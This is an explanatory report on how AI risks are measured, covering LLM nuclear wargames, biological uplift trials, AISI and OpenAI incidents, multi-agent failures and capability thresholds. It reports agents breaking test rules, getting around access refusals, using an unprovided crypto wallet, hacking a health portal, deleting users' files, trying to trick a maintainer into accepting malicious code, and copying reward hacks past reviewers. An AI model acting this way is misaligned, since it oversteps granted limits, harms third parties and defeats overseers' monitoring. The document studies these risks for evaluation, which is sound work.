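In the 11th turn of a 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a show of force. GPT-5.2 instead aimed its weapons at Claude's major cities and demanded surrender, an action with a value of 850, and won outright. The balance swung by about nine points in at most two turns.

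### Escalation without a winner

Earlier wargames played by language models had no winner. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model governed eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, such as signing a trade agreement or launching a cyberattack. Another model then described the consequences.

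The researchers scored each nation by the severity of its actions. A de-escalating action scored −2, military posturing 4, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60, so 30 de-escalating actions would cancel out one nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start. In a scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 newer models.

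This score measures disposition rather than capability, because it doesn't record whether a nation achieved its goals. Nuclear strikes were about 7% of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. That version presumably had about the same knowledge of war as the ordinary GPT-4, so the difference in their behavior probably came from the inclinations each acquired in training.

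### Bluffs, misreadings and reversals

Payne's games have winners, but they also record how each model treats its opponent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when it chose low-level actions, but went further than it had signalled 70% of the time when it chose mid-level ones. GPT-5.2 built up a record of restraint. In the 19th turn of one game, Gemini cited that record and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of battlefield nuclear strikes. A solo test could not have revealed this surprise, because it depended on what Gemini had predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour.

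The evidence of bluffing is weaker than it looks. According to Payne's description of a turn, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation, but it couldn't mislead the opponent about that turn's move.

The models' results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

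| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed in other ways. According to the briefing for one deadline scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the two deadline scenarios without such an immediate threat to survival, so that threat can't be the whole explanation.

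GPT-5.2's wins show that it could beat these opponents. Its losses in games without a deadline therefore seem to reflect unwillingness to escalate, much as refusals can lower a model's score on hacking tasks it can do. A tester who had seen only those games might have called GPT-5.2 both the weakest and the safest of the three.

### Rules that reward escalation

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight concession options. Axios' headline, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), presents the nuclear use as a preference. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study with Rivera: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

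The rules may be a simpler explanation. Territory goes to whichever side takes the more extreme action, so a concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes even more. A threat against cities has its full effect only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. If both sides launch an all-out attack in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but a side that launches alone can still win, and it loses no points for the people it kills. The models couldn't see the values of their options, but they saw the result of every turn, so they could learn that escalation was rewarded.

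The game also rules out deals that benefit both sides, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended in such a deal, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) rebuilds that crisis as a game of up to four moves, in which a model proposes the actions and a standard algorithm picks the best path. In 60 runs, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. The model may have known how the real crisis ended, and the designers were trying to reproduce that ending. Still, in both studies the games tended to end the way the design favoured.

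The results also depend on the accident rule, which can move an action up the scale by as many as three steps. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident raised to the top of the scale. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the rule because the nuclear part of the scale has so few steps that one accident can cross much of it. Including accidents is reasonable because they happen in real crises, but the designer chose their rate, so it gives no information about the models.

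### One model in three tests

Two other studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and had eight models recommend what a real country, such as France or Pakistan, should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. No opponent responded to the models' choices, and there was no winner.

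*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presents its scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The model advises a country whose leaders expect it to "WIN", and makes only the last move, after nine fixed rounds of rising tension. Only its country has nuclear weapons, so launching guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

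| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country, with no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a country for 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Advises a country whose leaders expect to win | 100% of answers |

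A model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game than in a single question. If it used them 2% of the time on each turn, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. GPT-5.2 used them in one in six of Payne's games without a deadline, so that result is no sign that it was more aggressive there than in Jensen's test. It used them in all eight games with a deadline, which does suggest it was more aggressive, because at 2% per turn it would have used them in only about a fifth of 11-turn games, the average length with a deadline.

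The table can't show which difference between the tests mattered most. The models might have been responding to the announcement of a contest, the deadline, an opponent, or the lack of a penalty for launching. To find out, researchers have to change one feature at a time.

### Changing one thing at a time

Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of their prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. GPT-5.2 then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, 8.3 points, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. If GPT-5.2 reacts similarly to such wording elsewhere, wording alone probably doesn't explain why it used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games.

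Other small changes had much larger effects. Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, which had no bearing on strategy. The model's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, even though it was already winning comfortably. When it was told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral 7B. When they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%.

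| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea as the acting country instead of the United States (Jensen and colleagues, average of eight models) | Nuclear threats or use | 10% | 31% |
| An instruction to reason in English (Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Launches | 40% | 93% |
| Reasoning in Japanese instead of English (Touchent, same model) | Launches | 93% | 37% |
| A reminder to consider de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter, Mistral 7B) | Escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 |
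| Less random answers (Elbaum and Panter, same model) | Escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 |

Elbaum and Panter argue that their results make calls to restrict these models in national security premature. The results show that at least one model could choose peaceful actions when prompted, which counts against the idea that models don't understand de-escalation. But they cover only one small model, and if a 50-word prompt can make it less aggressive, a different prompt of that length might make it more aggressive. The study also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so it can't show whether restraint made the model less effective.

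The list of permitted actions also matters. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an added option, "None of the above". Models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of the rest. In the arms-control scenarios, where the original choice was only whether to cooperate, all 14 answers that rejected both options proposed cooperating on conditions. Some refusals to cooperate in the main test may therefore have come from the lack of a middle option. But for 70% of the proposed alternatives, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the model's usual answer, so adding the option may not change the overall results much.

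None of these experiments changed what counted as winning. Touchent's came closest by comparing three situations in which the same launch was more or less necessary. Claude Opus 4.6 launched 90% of the time when it was losing badly, but never when the sides were level or it was ahead. GPT-5.2 launched every time in all three. A direct test would run Payne's game twice, once with the present scoring and once with heavy losses for any side that uses nuclear weapons. Winning under both rules would show capability, while continuing to launch after it had become a losing move would show a disposition to launch.

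Researchers would also need to repeat each game many times, because the result of a single game can depend on a choice that the model would not make again. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others.

### Real crises are contests too

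Researchers who use these games can reply that a contest is the right setting, because a government consulting a model in a crisis would describe an adversary and ask how to prevail. Rivera and colleagues expect military users to give models goals and historical background, much as their study did. On this view, a prompt without rivals or stakes would be artificial, and a model's restraint in response to it would offer little reassurance.

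This is a good reason to include rivals and deadlines, but it does not justify a scoring rule with no penalty for destroying cities. Real leaders want to win and also to avoid a nuclear war. The profile of one of Payne's two leaders lists avoiding war among its concerns, but that concern has no effect on the score.

The most relevant prompt depends on the danger. Someone planning an attack can choose the wording that makes a model most aggressive, so a tester worried about misuse should look for the worst case. A defence ministry choosing a model as an adviser needs to know how it responds to the prompts its staff would write. People who fear an AI takeover need to know what a model does when nobody has told it that it is in a contest, and they can't learn this from a wargame whose prompt describes one.

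### Comparing models with human players

None of the three nuclear studies from 2026 included human players, so they can't show whether people under the same rules would have been more restrained. The best comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 214 national security experts. They formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional clash with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams of the same kind. The teams didn't play against each other, and their choices in the first round had no effect on the second.

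Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 matched the experts best by this count, but it was not the safest model. It became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's summary of them, in which the models were significantly more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they had to write out a discussion between the team's members, which brought them closer to the experts. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions.

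More recently, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations, three of which had two rounds. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and agreement fell to 16% to 33% in the second. Each question had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

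The models therefore resembled people in their opening moves, but by the second round they matched people's choices little better than chance. That is a problem for using them in place of human players, because much of what a wargame is supposed to test is how players adapt to events. The drop may not be entirely due to the models, though. Each role seems to have had only one group of students, so the study can't show how often two groups of people would have agreed.

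The models' explanations in this study mostly stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. But the models' actions, like the students', became more severe in the second round. A tester who read only the explanations would have missed the escalation.

Researchers can also check wargame results against history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with records of how people behaved in territorial crises between 1945 and 2015. Researchers can use such records to help validate models' threats and concessions, but not to confirm that their nuclear decisions are realistic, because the records contain no nuclear exchange between great powers.

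People can also play directly against a model that responds to their moves. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), 15 defence attachés and military representatives from NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia in a scenario where a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The designers' prompt required the model to weigh Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation in every turn, so the game tested the designers' theory of how Russia makes decisions as much as it tested the model.

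### People playing out a crisis caused by AI

Designers use the second kind of wargame to learn about people and institutions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise by the research organisation RAND about losing control of AI. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security and have to recommend a response.

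The companion report *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the series this exercise belongs to. Each scenario presents an urgent crisis that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A person playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. RAND hopes to learn how the United States should prepare for such events. Girven, also of RAND, describes the games as a test of whether society can stay in control when events move faster than before.

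The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs wargames in which one person plays the AI and others play governments, AI companies and safety researchers. The AI's player draws its goals from a set that includes harmless and dangerous ones, so the other players can't be sure what those goals are. The project also drew on wargames when it wrote its scenario.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In one of these games, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and the humans won easily because they paused its development. In another, China had that role but much less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won easily.

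Neither game measured how capable an AI would be. A person playing a superintelligence can't plan better than a person, so the AI's advantage has to come from the umpire, who decides whether its hacking or persuasion succeeds. An umpire who expects AI to be overwhelmingly strong will tend to rule in its favor, so its wins in those games aren't evidence that a real AI would win.

The human side of the game is more informative. Suppose several groups of officials want to shut down a rogue system but find that nobody has the authority to order it. That would be worth knowing however capable the AI turned out to be, and a government could fix it before a crisis. Four runs may be enough to discover such a problem, but they can't show how often a real government would fail. To learn how much the AI's capability matters, the designers would have to run the same crisis many times with similar groups,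 varying the abilities the umpire gives the AI.

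## Whether catastrophe requires beating anyone

An AI might cause a catastrophe without beating anyone. It could teach a would-be terrorist skills they lacked, or do damage while carrying out an ordinary job. Many AI systems could also cause harm together without any of them trying to. Contest measures, such as wargame results, might therefore give no warning of these risks, and task measures have gaps too.

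### Helping the wrong person

The clearest example is biological misuse. Someone who wanted to start an outbreak would first have to do difficult laboratory work, which involves no opponent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge. An AI that taught the skill would be dangerous whether or not it could outwit anybody.

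An uplift trial measures how much such help is worth. It works much like a drug trial:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and assign them to groups at random. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the AI, and their enthusiasm would look like its effect.
2. One group uses the AI as well as the internet. The comparison group has only the internet, because a search engine could already teach an attacker a good deal.
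3. Both groups attempt a stand-in for the harmful task, such as harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.
4. Assessors mark the results without knowing who had the AI.

One way to express the result is:

uplift = success rate with the AI ÷ success rate with the internet alone

This is a task measure, but it tests a person using a model rather than the model alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, had 153 novices work alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%),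 compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79.

With only nine successes, this result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

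The results for partial progress are somewhat clearer. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated uplift of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group lost faith in its models, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

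Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and computing problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so many participants did not get the most out of them. The written part of the study had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI.

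Both trials used models from mid-2025, so model age doesn't explain the gap between their results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A trial of novices could therefore understate the help a biology student would get.

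*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the Active Site trial, found that bad advice was also part of the problem. One task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped nearly four in five. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% of those 29 finished.

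The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then finished, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true gain might be smaller, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the estimate weakens the view that the need for practical skill will stop novices however good the models become.

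A trial this size also can't rule out rare successes. If one novice in 100 could finish with an AI's help, a group of 77 would have no successes 46% of the time. Even a 1% success rate could matter a great deal if one success could start an epidemic.

Cheaper studies stop at the planning stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a language model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts marked the plans without knowing which group each came from. Some plans made with the model contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But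 the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, so good instructions alone are weak evidence of uplift.

The choice of comparison group can also hide uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared Beam, the developer's new model, with an existing model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible way to estimate how much releasing Beam would add to the risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the one before, ten releases that each raise the success rate by 10% will all look harmless, although together they multiply it by 2.6.

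Contest measures would have given no useful warning here, because a model's skill at poker or hacking is a poor guide to how well it can coach a beginner. Knowledge tests gave an early warning but exaggerated the danger, because the same generation of models that could outscore experts on these tests helped novices only modestly, if at all, in the laboratory. The laboratory trial came closer to measuring the real danger, but its results appeared six months after it ended, when newer models were already in use. Testers need both kinds of task measure, with quick tests of each new model and occasional laboratory trials to check how much the quick tests exaggerate the danger.

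### Harm on the way to finishing a job

An agent can also do harm while working on a task to which nobody would object. In July 2026 AISI published the rates at which models broke the rules of its hacking tests, each of which sets limits on what a model may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and all five tried. The Decoder gives the rates:

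| Model | Runs in which it tried to break the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could easily explain the small gaps between neighbours in the table, but probably not the gap between the top and the bottom. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor that searched the records could have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

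AISI found no clear link between these rates and capability. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, had the lowest rate of the five. The rate measures a disposition, and AISI thinks it depends heavily on how developers train their models. But the resulting harm also depends on ability. Suppose an agent breaks the rules on 100 of 1,000 tasks and gets away with it 10 times. A more able agent with the same 10% rate might get away with it 50 times.

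Soon after AISI published these rates, its tests affected people outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had open internet access and some safeguards were off. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The report's figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

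These rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use. A mistake in the setup led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, although others misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't tell to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional. The ten runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

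Similar things have happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its models acting without authorisation. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically learned of them or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model doing research took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, on June 26, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after raising the question in its written reasoning of whether this was ethical. OpenAI found out in September.

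The best-known case also dates from June. An OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI took months to disclose this, a delay the prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI hasn't named the website in the hospital-bed case, so the two accounts may describe the same incident.

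Some of the damage involved no barrier. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, says that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. The users weren't trying to stop it, because they didn't know they needed to.

An ordinary task score could have been misleading in several of these cases. An agent that gets around a refusal will complete more tasks than one that stops and asks, so a tester who checks only the final answer will give the reckless agent the higher score. OpenAI's training had this flaw. In the hospital-bed case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's argument that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes more of it likely.

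A contest measure wouldn't have helped either, since the agents weren't competing against anyone. The useful warning came from reading the records of task tests to see how the models had worked. AISI's hacking tests were meant to measure capability, but the same runs also showed how often the models broke rules. Testers could use this method to check for file deletion by putting valuable data where an agent might delete it and checking afterwards whether it was still there.

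Counts of published incidents are much less informative than rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often. Anthropic may have published more, and including OpenAI's later list of 19 would have greatly changed the comparison. Neither company's count includes the number of tasks its agents completed without trouble.

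### When many systems interact

Testing one agent at a time would also miss harm that arises between agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the events closely resembled the run-up to another group's attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it.

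*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals and leave one another or their users worse off. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that people don't want, as the vending agents did when they fixed prices.

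In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members all had the same goal. In one experiment, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 cases would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

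Teams tended to save money in ways that were worse for patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software, which means it missed about 16 or 17 more cases out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so one test of a team is weak evidence of how it will do at a different job.

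Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, and teams were less likely to check whether the finished software was safe. Agents that noticed a problem often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Giving the team a group chat or having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them.

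Teams of agents did worse when their members worked for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a queue for releasing software. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients seen in time without anyone else permanently losing their place, and the others are percentages of the best possible result.

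| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

Some of this was conflict in Hammond's sense. In the budget experiment, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually had better overall results, so a group score alone would have favoured the agents that interfered. But much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

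In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent achieved without them. The instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. But they were specific to the clinic, and someone had to see the teams fail before writing them.

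Bad behaviour can also spread between agents, which doesn't fit neatly into any of Hammond's categories because the agents needn't agree on anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem whose faulty test it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

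Even if each agent rarely cheats, cheating has many chances to start in a large team. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat 69% of the time, and the others might then copy it. In most of the experiments, however, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. The cheating also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

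Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid warns against generalising from this, because another study found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A test of a single agent would have missed most of this, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that operators can't use such tests to forecast how a team will behave. A contest rating would have been no better, because it rewards an agent for doing well at others' expense. The warning came from task measures in which a whole group was given a job and the result was scored for everyone affected. The groups tested have to resemble the ones companies use, because a new instruction or a different team leader can change the outcome.

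None of these experiments came close to a catastrophe. If one hospital's agents miss urgent patients, staff may notice and send the patients elsewhere, but that won't work if every hospital in the region uses the same model and has the same problem.

### Do police and monitors count as opponents?

People who think of danger as a contest reply that there is always an opponent, and that the tests above leave it out. A terrorist has to get past the police, an outbreak has to outpace public health services, and a reckless agent has to escape its monitors.

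The reply is strongest for policing, because police have aims opposed to a terrorist's and adapt to what terrorists do. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by asking security experts to estimate how likely the authorities were to stop a plan at each stage, but nobody was looking for the participants. A trial could come closer to a contest by having experienced investigators try to distinguish people preparing the stand-in task from others doing ordinary work, with and without AI on each side.

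Even when the police stop some attacks, the number that succeed depends on how many people have the skill to carry one out. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 1% of them have the skill, and the police stop half of those. Five attacks succeed. If an AI raises the skilled share to 4% without helping anyone hide, 20 succeed. To bring the number back to five, the police would have to stop 35 of the 40 skilled attackers, or 87.5%. A contest measure that recorded only how often the police caught a skilled attacker would stay at 50%. An uplift trial would show the fourfold increase, and the police could use that to work out how much better they had to become.

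Public health fits the reply less well. Health officials respond to an outbreak, but the outbreak isn't trying to beat them, much as Carlsmith says of contamination from a nuclear accident. In the risk formula, vaccines and hospital beds reduce vulnerability and consequences, and a government can test them in a drill that involves no AI. It is more useful to ask whether an obstacle adapts to what the AI does than whether it makes harm harder, because by the second test a locked door or a difficult experiment would count as an opponent and every task would be a contest.

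Monitors can stop agents, but only if they are watching. The agents in AISI's incident were active for up to three days before an alarm went off, and staff then stopped them within about an hour. OpenAI took months to notice some of its cases, so for most of that time there was no contest. Defenders may also lack the right tools. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, it ran into the safeguards of leading American models and used a Chinese open model instead.

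A monitor can also win almost every encounter and still fail to prevent harm. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved one of 172 cheats. Scored as a contest, the reviewer won more than 99% of the time, but the other agents could still see the rejected work, and 34% of them went on to cheat. In a different experiment, an honest agent's warning in the team's chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 agents to 18.

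## How the choice of measure moves thresholds and decisions

AI developers test models partly to decide which safeguards the models need. Several developers have published capability thresholds, levels of measured capability at which they require stronger safeguards. A threshold's wording determines which tests count as evidence and how soon a model crosses it.

Crossing a capability threshold can have large consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the top level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

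### What the thresholds require

The table sorts some of the main thresholds by what a tester would have to measure. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its framework. The thresholds from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also date from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The EU's code of practice describes risks but leaves developers to define the levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the code's wording on cyber offence.

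| Framework | Risk | What the model must do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biological and chemical | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Uplift |
| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Defended target or task |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Devise and carry out new attacks "against hardened targets", or exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems | Defended target |
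| OpenAI, Critical | Self-improvement | "Fully automated AI R&D" | Task |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI research | "Fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Task |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Cyber | Give enough help with attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and its consequences |
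| EU code | Cyber | Enable major attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | Uplift |

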